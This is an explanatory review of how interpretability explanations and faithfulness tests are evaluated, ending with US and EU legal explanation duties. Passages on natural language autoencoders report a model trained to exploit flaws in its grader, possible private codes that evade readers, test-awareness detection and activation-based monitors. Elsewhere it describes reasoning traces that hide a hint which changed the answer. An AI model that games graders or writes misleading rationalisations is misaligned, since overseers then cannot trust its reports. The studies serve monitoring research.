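
Scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that most of the variation in scores comes from choices in the scoring pipeline. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, for instance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher simulation scores on average than Llama 70B did. A score is more informative when compared with the score of a randomly chosen description in the same pipeline.

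### When a part is active and what it does

All these scores concern *when* a neuron or feature is active, so a description can score perfectly even if it leaves out what the neuron or feature does. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the GPT-2 work, a neuron that activates on full stops might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might count sentences. "Active on full stops" fits both. To tell them apart, a researcher has to change the activation and see whether this affects the model's capitalisation or its count of sentences.

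In one test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* treated each description as a claim that the neuron carries the named concept through the model's computation, then intervened on the neuron to check it. It found little evidence that the neurons had the causal role their descriptions implied. Some descriptions could still be correct, since a model may spread one function over many neurons, and changing one of them would then have little effect.

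Paulo and colleagues developed an *intervention score* for features. They have the explained model write text twice, once normally and once with the feature altered. Another language model then estimates how probable the description is after reading each text:

score = the average of [log p(description | altered text) − log p(description | normal text)]

In an invented example, the probability of the description "words about reputation" rises from 1% to 4%, so the pair of texts contributes ln(4%/1%) ≈ 1.39. One real feature made the model write words about reputation, but the texts that activated it shared no simple pattern. Its detection score was 0.6, a little above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

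A strong enough intervention on a feature can make a model repeat the same few words, which are easy to describe whatever the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by how far they shift the model's next-token probabilities. Features from a trained autoencoder scored higher than features from an untrained one, and they scored higher with their own descriptions than with randomly assigned ones.

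Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so developers who want to steer a model by changing a feature can't rely on a high fuzzing score. They may not need the intervention score if they only want to be alerted when a certain topic comes up.

### Translating activations into free text

Some newer tools translate the whole list of activations at one or more points in a text into sentences, rather than labeling one feature at a time. *LatentQA* trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations, and later versions are known as *activation oracles*. Someone might ask one, "Does the model represent this user as a doctor?"

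The obvious check is to compare the translation with the text the explained model was reading. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) does this by asking questions about the text's gist and details, and by measuring how many of the text's names and numbers reappear in the translation. This catches invented details, but a translator can get an excellent score by merely reconstructing the prompt from the activations, even though the user already has the prompt.

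In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) gave an ordinary language model questions from earlier tests, such as which currency a country uses, along with the prompt but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the ordinary model got 64% right, the same as a translator trained to read activations. The translator could have recovered the country's name from the activations and answered from its own general knowledge.

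To rule this out, Li and colleagues trained the explained model on biographies of invented people with invented tastes. Translators that had never seen the biographies answered none of the questions about these people correctly. The researchers then trained only the translator on the biographies. It still gave the biographies' answers to 12% to 45% of questions, depending on the topic. Guessing among about ten possible answers could account for the lowest figure but not the highest.

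The reversed experiment is good evidence that translators add their own knowledge. The zeros in the first experiment are harder to interpret, because the activations may not have contained the answers in an accessible form. On a related set of invented people, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations was right only 18% to 38% of the time.

Another way to prevent copying is to ask about something the explained model hasn't written yet. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) had a language model split reasoning traces in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received only activations from the first part. Training on these questions made oracles more specific and gave the largest single improvement on AObench, the researchers' own set of tests.

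AObench scores vagueness separately from invention, because an oracle can avoid false statements by saying almost nothing. On yes-or-no questions, accuracy alone can understate how well an oracle distinguishes "yes" cases from "no" cases. On one task, an oracle that tended to answer "no" was right 50% of the time, which looks like guessing. But the probability it gave to "yes" separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

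Researchers can also plant a fact and see whether the translator finds it. In the secret-word test, they train a model on a word that it never writes, then ask an oracle for the word. The oracle that Bauer and colleagues tested was right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and accepted a word only if it appeared in at least eight, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases passed the filter. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) likewise found that agreement across twenty samples gave the most reliable confidence estimates for free-text answers.

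### Translating there and back

*Natural language autoencoders* (NLAs) need no questions with known answers for their main training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, make two modified copies of the explained model. One turns activations into text, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for an accurate reconstruction, which they measure as

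fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means they are perfect. The trained NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. The method resembles simulation scoring, since a second model predicts activations from words, but here the score is also used to train the model that writes the descriptions.

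Training can therefore reward text that is useful to the second copy but misleading to people, as might happen if the two copies developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the text, reordering its points and translating it into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the text's ordinary meaning. The NLAs sometimes quoted the prompt, but their text was too short to copy all of it.

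They also invented details at a substantial rate, which did not fall with training. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one NLA named a specific source that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. However, these checks cover only statements about the prompt, not statements about what the model was planning.

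The researchers tested such statements by changing the model's activations. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. The NLA's text at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited related words to match. They then rebuilt activations from both versions of the text and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

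That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but a hidden instruction rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text made the model give odd numbers more often. This is better evidence that the text described something the model was using. But the setup was fragile, and the model's behaviour did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

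NLAs also helped an automated auditor investigate a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it. Without access to the training data, the auditor discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in under 3% with other tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). But the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so it already contained the same hidden knowledge. Some of its text may have come from its own weights instead of the activations it was reading, as the experiments by Li and colleagues suggest. That would be a problem for someone who wants to know what the model was computing at a particular moment, though it hardly matters to an auditor who only wants to find the motive.

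*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports results in which NLA text reflected the translator's processing more than the explained model's. It also compared an NLA with an activation oracle on the same activations, and their outputs shared fewer than half of their concepts.

When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can still check whether a measurement moves in the expected direction. NLA text indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 thought it was being tested on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations. Across eleven tests, the rate fell or stayed the same when researchers made the prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as the model's degree of suspicion. On one test, NLA text showed less suspicion than the model's own responses did, apparently because the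 researchers had translated only 50 tokens of each long response.

### Use in monitoring

In May 2026, Anthropic considered NLAs too compute-intensive for large-scale monitoring during training, because they write hundreds of tokens for each activation they translate. By December, the company was running production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The work is urgent partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider the new tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

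For now, NLA text is most useful as a lead to check by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. NLA text referred to Russian long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated reply. They searched the training data and found such examples.

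## Do the faithfulness tests themselves work?

Researchers check a faithfulness test by constructing cases in which they have grounds to believe that one explanation is more faithful than another, then seeing whether the test ranks them the same way. They rely on such cases because there are no known values of faithfulness to compare the test's results against. To construct them, they have used random explanations, reasons planted during training, edited models and labels from human experts. An easier check is whether a test gives consistent results, which requires no right answer.

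### Consistency

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes reliability (whether a measure gives consistent results) from validity (whether it measures what it should). A scale that always reads 5 kg too high is reliable but not valid. The paper borrows its method from psychological testing and treats each image as an examiner who ranks the same attribution methods.

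One study made heat maps for 10,000 small images with four attribution methods and an edge detector, which ignores the model, and scored the maps with three measures. One measure deleted the most relevant pixels first, and another deleted the least relevant first, which should barely affect the classifier if the map is good. The third correlated each pixel's attribution with the effect of changing that pixel alone. Krippendorff's alpha, used here to measure how much the ranking of methods agreed across images, was at most 0.48, and at most 0.18 for the correlation measure.

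The measures also gave conflicting results. Gradient times input and SHAP did well in the test that deletes the most relevant pixels first, but the edge detector was among the best in the test that deletes the least relevant first. For SHAP, the two deletion scores had a correlation of 0.77 across images. This positive correlation means the tests tended to conflict, because a large fall in the classifier's score is good in the first test and bad in the second. The classifier probably loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels are missing.

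A measure can have a low alpha and still be correct. If one method is more faithful on frogs and another on ships, a perfect measure would rank them differently from image to image. But a method's average score would then be a poor guide to how faithful its map is for a new image. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one small network and present their results as an example of what can go wrong. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later reused two of their checks. Shanklin and colleagues add that even a consistent measure may rest on an unsuitable definition of faithfulness.

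### Random explanations

Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, introduced *diagnosticity*, which is how often a test scores the more faithful of two explanations higher:

D(F) = P(test F scores u above v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Diagnosticity is the probability that a faithfulness test scores a faithful explanation, u, above an unfaithful one, v. A perfect test has a diagnosticity of 1, and a coin flip has 0.5. The researchers created v by giving each word in a text a random score, and u by using an ordinary attribution method, such as LIME or gradients. They could not guarantee that u was always more faithful than v, but they proved that if u is more faithful with a probability above 95%, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by less than 5 percentage points.

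Comprehensiveness scored highest of the six tests, averaging 77% on one type of text classifier and 76% on another. Sufficiency scored 74% and 75%. Both needed at most five model runs per explanation, while two other tests needed a run for every word, or about 193 for a film review. The worst test, which checks whether removing the top-ranked word changes the label, scored 8% and 10%. Removing one word seldom changes the label, so the two explanations being compared usually both failed, and Chan and colleagues counted such ties as wrong choices.

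A test's ability to reject random scores does not help a developer choose between LIME and gradients. Two tests that did better than chance at rejecting random scores disagreed on one example, "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Sufficiency ranked LIME's explanation worst of four, while a test that counts how many words must be removed before the label changes ranked it best.

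The assumption that real methods beat random ones is also open to doubt. In the ROAR experiments on images, Hooker and colleagues found that gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than random ranking, yet both count as faithful under this assumption. The results also depend on the setup. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) used normalised versions of the two leading tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, on a partly overlapping set of texts, and their diagnosticity averaged only 0.39 and 0.35 respectively. "Soft" versions, which account for the size of each word's attribution, reached 0.53 and 0.46.

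### Planted shortcuts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted the reason for a model's predictions so that they would know what it was. They copied some of the texts in a dataset, inserted a made-up token such as "#0" or "#1" at a random position in each copy, and set the label according to the token. They then trained a classifier on the original and altered texts. In harder versions, the token counted only if a second token was also present, or the label depended on the order of two tokens. A faithful attribution should rank the planted tokens first.

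Testing explanations with planted tokens assumes that the model uses those tokens, which Bastings and colleagues checked in two ways. Their classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time on new texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Classifiers trained on the original data alone were right 50% of the time on the same texts, so nothing else in the texts revealed the label. Together, these results are unusually good evidence of what a model relied on.

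Some of the most popular versions of attribution methods did badly even on simple shortcuts. A method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well on one of the two types of classifier. Details that papers often treat as minor, such as which norm turns a gradient into a single score, could make a large difference.

A made-up token that perfectly predicts the label is much simpler than most reasons behind a model's predictions, so a method that finds "#1" may still mishandle "not funny". Planted causes have since become common in tests on language models, such as the hidden instructions that ContextCite had to find and the secret words that researchers asked activation oracles to reveal.

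### Two edited models, one answer

For explanations written in sentences, random text would be too easy to reject, so Zaman and Srivastava edit the model being explained. Suppose the question is "Is Rihanna a singer?" In one edited version of the model, Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both versions answer "No", but for different reasons. "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first version, and "Rihanna is a lawyer" only for the second. The tester takes one version and applies a faithfulness test to both explanations. The test's *causal diagnosticity* is the share of such comparisons in which the faithful explanation scores higher.

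In the main experiments, the edit was a new fact placed in the prompt, and the explanations were constructed to mention it. There were four tasks:

- *Fact checking* used questions like the one about Rihanna.
- *Analogy* used questions such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ___". In one version of the model Paris is the capital of France, and in the other it is only a French city. Both should answer "France".
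- *Object counting* asked, for example, how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. An edit that makes the countertop a fruit and the grape a piece of furniture leaves the answer at two.
- *Multi-hop reasoning* used 200 questions that require several facts, one of which the edits changed.

The seven tests were word insertion, simulatability, CC-SHAP and four ways of altering a reasoning trace. CC-SHAP appears twice below because it works both on explanations written after the answer and on traces. Each cell gives the score for Qwen2.5-7B, then for Gemma-2-9B:

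| Test | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word insertion | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| CC-SHAP, trace | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
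| Cutting the trace short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Replacing the trace with filler | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing the trace | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |

No test reliably beat chance. Paraphrasing came closest, with scores above 0.5 in all eight cells, but only five of these were statistically significant and the highest was 0.61. On multi-hop questions, no test did significantly better than chance. A test that works on one model may also fail on another. On fact checking, the filler test picked the right explanation 82% of the time for Qwen but only 28% of the time for Gemma, so a developer who validated it on Qwen and then used it on Gemma would usually get the wrong answer.

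The zeros in the first two rows overstate how badly the tests do. Word insertion and simulatability give coarse results, so the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a wrong choice. When Zaman and Srivastava converted the trace tests to pass or fail, the score for cutting the trace short fell from 0.75 to 0.03 on fact checking with Qwen. A test that passed or failed each explanation at random would score 0.25, so 0.5 is too strict a standard for such tests. But a test that nearly always ties is still no help in deciding which of the two explanations to believe.

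These results are valid only if the edit changed the reason for the answer, and it may not have. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the other explanation. It nearly always was for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, probably because a sentence in the prompt cannot easily override something as well known as the capital of France. The labels for analogies are therefore unreliable, and the highest score in the table, 0.94 for CC-SHAP on that task, has no clear meaning.

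Passing this check doesn't prove that a test measures faithfulness. If a prompt describes Rihanna as a researcher, an explanation that repeats this becomes more predictable, whether or not the model used the statement to answer. Changing the model's weights instead of the prompt gave a similar pattern of scores, which is somewhat reassuring. Several tests also did badly on fact checking, the task with the most successful edits. Four of the tests were tried on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, and they did not consistently improve with model size.

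### Labels from human experts

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 reasoning traces as faithful or unfaithful. The traces came from four language models answering questions on logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts looked for steps that justify an answer the model had already settled on, and for steps with no real connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

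The experts' agreement on the final labels was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), after they had discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they could not settle. Two people working separately would probably agree less.

Shen and colleagues then compared eleven automatic methods with the labels. LLM judges usually did best. The stronger of two judges had an F1 score of 0.78 on logic traces from Llama 3.1, but only 0.42 on mathematics traces from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges had an advantage because they and the experts both looked for visible faults in the same text, whereas a test that deletes steps and reruns the model uses different evidence.

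*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, July 2026) reanalysed the benchmark and found that the labels were closely tied to whether the answer was correct. Of 340 traces labelled unfaithful, 233 (69%) ended in a wrong answer. This figure depends on the version of the data, and the counts in the original paper give 204 of 389 (52%).

Angdembay and colleagues measured detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen unfaithful trace higher than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5. A detector that flags every wrong answer catches 233 of the 340 unfaithful traces (68.5%) and correctly leaves 682 of the 963 faithful ones unflagged (70.8%). Because it gives only two possible scores, its AUROC is the average of these rates, about 0.70. On the 633 traces with a full set of scores,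 Angdembay and colleagues report 0.696 for this detector, and the only purpose-built measure that beat it was an LLM judge. On the original paper's counts, the wrong-answer detector's AUROC would be about 0.64.

| Detector | All traces | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness of the answer | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step removal, used as intended | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| LLM judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

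The judge's figures come from all 1,303 labelled traces. The judge was not given the correct answers, but its scores partly tracked whether an answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.684 for detecting wrong answers. Among wrong answers alone, where this could not improve its results, the judge did clearly worse than among right answers but still better than chance. No other measure showed a detectable signal among the wrong answers, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

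### Why step removal pointed the wrong way

The step-removal score is the average change in the probability of the answer when each step of a trace is deleted in turn. A higher score is supposed to mean a more faithful trace, but unfaithful traces tended to score higher, so the AUROC was well below 0.5. When the answer was right, the average score was 0.23 for faithful traces and 0.41 for unfaithful ones.

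Angdembay and colleagues suggest that the score measures how much the model depends on the text. If a model can easily solve a problem, such as the earlier one about the price of pens, deleting a line of its working hardly matters, because it can redo the calculation. If it cannot solve the problem and wrote steps to fit an answer it got some other way, it may depend entirely on those steps to give that answer again. Deleting one then has a large effect, so the made-up working looks more faithful.

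They found the same inversion in a second experiment, where they collected traces from questions that a model got wrong until a hint gave it the right answer. The traces did not mention the hint. In distinguishing these traces from those for questions the model had solved without help, the step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. This fits their explanation, but the support is weaker than it seems because the comparison traces came only from questions the model could already solve, a limitation they acknowledge.

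If a model can give the answer without its written steps, perhaps the steps played no part in producing it, and the step-removal score was right while the human labels were wrong. We can't tell from the score, because a model may use steps it does not need. *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness* (2026), by Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, gives some reason not to blame the labels alone. According to Angdembay and colleagues, it also reports below-chance AUROCs for tests of this type, using cases constructed to have a known right answer instead of relying on human judgement.

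### Can a reader see unfaithfulness?

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe a model's internal reasoning. Their labels depend on the assumption that unfaithfulness usually leaves visible signs in the text. But a skipped step isn't always a sign of unfaithfulness, because a model may do a simple calculation without writing it down. A trace can also look flawless and omit what produced the answer. In one example from Angdembay and colleagues, Llama answered E to a mathematics problem. After a hint that the answer was B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that did not mention the hint. An expert who read only that trace would have had no reason to mark it as unfaithful.

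The experts could probably tell which answers were wrong, and may have judged those traces more harshly. If so, some of the link between wrong answers and unfaithfulness comes from how the experts labelled the traces. Angdembay and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

Some evidence suggests that the labels reflect more than appearance. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Llama's internal activations to recognise traces in which an unmentioned hint had changed the answer. Without further training, these classifiers could partly separate the traces that experts had labelled faithful from those labelled unfaithful among Llama's wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.62. Classifiers given only the questions could not, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. But the effect was small, and the same experiment with Qwen found no such effect.

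The researchers made another kind of artificial example by telling models to justify a given answer. These traces were easy to detect, but classifiers trained on them did not transfer at all to the traces experts had labelled, apparently because the artificial traces did not resemble those the experts had labelled unfaithful. Unfaithful traces produced on instruction may therefore be a poor substitute for those that models produce by themselves.

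Human labels are reasonable ground truth for what a careful reader would find suspicious, but they haven't been shown to reflect what happened inside the model. So a detector that matches them perfectly could still miss every well-written rationalisation.

### Can LLM judges find a planted flaw?

Researchers can more easily test whether a judge notices a flaw in the text, because they can put the flaw there. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 competition mathematics solutions in which people had approved every step. In one set, a language model replaced a step near the middle with a plausible one that did not follow from the step before. In another, the researchers deleted between 10% and 70% of the middle steps.

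| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown the broken step, rejected it | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Shown the original step, rejected it | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Shown the whole broken solution, reported an error | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Shown the whole original solution, reported an error | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |
| Named the right step in the broken solution | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
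| Score for completeness with 70% of middle steps missing (0 to 4) | 2.95 | 3.29 | 2.91 |

When judging single steps, DeepSeek caught the most broken ones but also rejected almost 30% of the good ones. When judging whole solutions, all three judges reported errors in at least 40% of those where people had approved every step. Asking the judges to find a faulty step may have encouraged these false alarms. When they named the wrong step, they tended to pick one too early in the solution. o4-mini was more likely to miss a broken step written in words than one full of symbols, so it may also miss more errors in traces about law or medicine.

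Missing steps were harder for the judges to notice than broken ones. When 70% of the middle steps were deleted, the average reference score for completeness was 2.17, but the judges gave about 3. They seem to have mistaken smooth text for complete text. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1 with access to the deleted steps, so they are not an independent human standard.

These judges date from 2025 and each task used a single prompt, so newer models or better prompts may do better. But a broken step can still be faithful, because a model can reach an answer through a bad step and report it honestly. In 14 of 16 comparisons by Shen and colleagues, a judge that looked for errors in individual steps matched the experts' labels less well than one that looked for unfaithfulness in the whole trace.

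## How should criteria be chosen for a particular use?

A reliable faithfulness test can still be wrong for a particular use. Shanklin and colleagues start from the problem that tests can contradict each other. They call two criteria *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, one scores explanation A above explanation B and the other does the reverse. A single case is enough, so non-equivalent criteria may still agree most of the time.

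Their proof uses an invented model with four features. Its score is 20 when all four are present, and it falls by 12, 3, 2 or 1 when a tester removes the first, second, third or fourth feature alone. Three explanations compete, and each one's two highest-scoring features serve as its rationale:

| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
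|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is the best on one criterion. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, so its infidelity is zero. But features 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so its sufficiency is the worst of the three.

### Three choices inside a test

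Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness test down into three choices:

- **Comparisons:** which altered inputs the tester runs the model on.
- **Favourable response:** what the model's score should do if the explanation is right.
- **Combination:** how the tester turns the results into one number.

Comprehensiveness is tested by removing the rationale from the input, and a fall in the score is favourable. Sufficiency is tested by keeping only the rationale, and a score that stays high is favourable. With a single rationale, each test makes only one comparison, so there are no results to combine. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over rationales of five lengths, which gave the top 1% of words as much weight as the top 50%.

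Shanklin and colleagues argue that the criteria differ because an explanation can be read as more than one claim. "Amount requested, rents" could mean that the refusal depended on these two facts, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these facts were enough for a refusal, which sufficiency tests. They conclude that requiring an explanation to be faithful does not specify which claim to test, and that this has to be decided by how the explanation will be used.

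One framework expresses eight published criteria as comparisons of a model's scores on different inputs. This is good evidence that the criteria test different claims, but weaker evidence that they share one idea of accuracy, because the framework only admits tests of this form. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation would reject all eight, and knowing how the explanation will be used would not settle that dispute. The framework also excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and covers only attributions and rationales.

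### The notice a US lender must send

The paper's main example is the *adverse action notice*. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method of selecting reasons. In 2022, the federal consumer finance regulator said the duty applies in full when lenders use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the duty remains.

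Phi-2's text about the $92,000 loan, which left out the largest factor, would not meet this standard.

Congress required the notices because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to give reasons. It also wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could correct errors or improve.

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it:

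1. Group related features into factors that an applicant can understand, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference, which is the profile of an approved applicant.
3. Calculate each factor's contribution to the score with B-Shap, a version of the Shapley method behind SHAP that starts from this one reference.
4. Name the factors with the largest contributions.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure ranks possible notices in the same order as a faithfulness test that replaces groups of the applicant's factors with the reference's values. A notice scores high on this test if the predicted risk falls most when the replaced group contains many of the factors it names. In this form, the procedure depends on two choices about comparisons: which reference to use and how to treat factors that act together.

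In this setting, there are good reasons to choose a reference close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it. The official interpretation suggests, as one method, comparing the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Applicants also benefit most from learning what they lacked to qualify. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. An applicant compared with someone that strong could be given a reason about a factor on which they had already done well enough.

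It is harder to decide how to treat factors that act together. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments and recent credit inquiries act independently, raising the score by 3 and 2.5 respectively.

| Factor | B-Shap contribution | Fall in risk score if only this factor improves |
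|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High use of existing credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Suppose the applicant's score is 3.5 above the cut-off. Correcting the credit-use entry alone would then have secured the loan, but correcting either named factor alone would not. If the credit-use entry was wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

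Ranking factors by the last column would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose the lender adds a penalty when *either* of two factors is bad. If both are bad, improving just one doesn't remove the penalty, so this ranking would attribute none of it to either factor. B-Shap would divide the penalty between them. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave this choice open, and say anyone who uses B-Shap for notices needs to explain why shares of responsibility should decide which reasons an applicant sees. They also leave justifying the other two choices, the favourable response and the combination rule, to future work.

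### The European right to an explanation

European law puts more weight on the applicant's ability to contest a decision. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested her credit standing was very good. The company added only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

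The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let the person respond to the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. But the Austrian court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficient, which would tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that claims trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

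The Court of Justice's judgment does not say how to check that an explanation is accurate. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended giving the woman the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation, but the Court of Justice did not adopt this recommendation.

Someone with access to the model can easily test a counterfactual explanation by changing the data and running the model again. An applicant usually has no such access, so a regulator or court would have to run the test or order it. A correct counterfactual may also fall short of the US standard, which requires the principal reasons for a refusal. "An income of £45,000 would have secured the loan" identifies one sufficient change, but income may not have been one of those reasons.

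Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, for people significantly affected by a decision that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. It entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. The European Commission's *Article 86* states that the right applies only if other EU law does not already provide it. It may therefore matter most where a person makes the final decision with an AI's help, since the GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

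Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the general start date in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which gives the text as amended that July. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the amendments postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and it is unclear how far anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

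| | US notice | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Explicit: the factors actually scored | Explicit: the procedure actually applied | Implied by "meaningful" |
| **Intelligibility** | Implied by the aim of educating applicants | Explicit | Explicit: "clear" |
| **Ability to contest** | Applicants should be able to correct errors | The main purpose | Not explicit in the wording of the right |
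| **Prescribed test** | None | None | None |

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs notes in a manual for companies (2025) that the article gives no detailed instructions on how to comply. Under all three laws, a company therefore has to choose its own evidence that an explanation is accurate.

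### Four users and their priorities

Researchers have also tried to match criteria to uses more generally. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany. The participants listed priorities for two uses, improving a model and auditing one. They also designed three case studies but did not run them, so the lists are based on expert judgement.

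**A developer debugging a model** needs explanations that are faithful, stable and specific enough to suggest a repair. Users' satisfaction matters much less. In the seminar's example, a model sorts images of tumours into five types and has trouble telling type 2 from type 3. Experts correct its labels on 20 images, some with explanations and some without, and the developer retrains the model on the corrections. The explanations have helped if the corrections made with them improve the model more than those made without them. The participants suggest including only three errors among the 20 images, since more could destroy the experts' trust. But each expert would then have only three chances to catch an error, so the study would need many experts.

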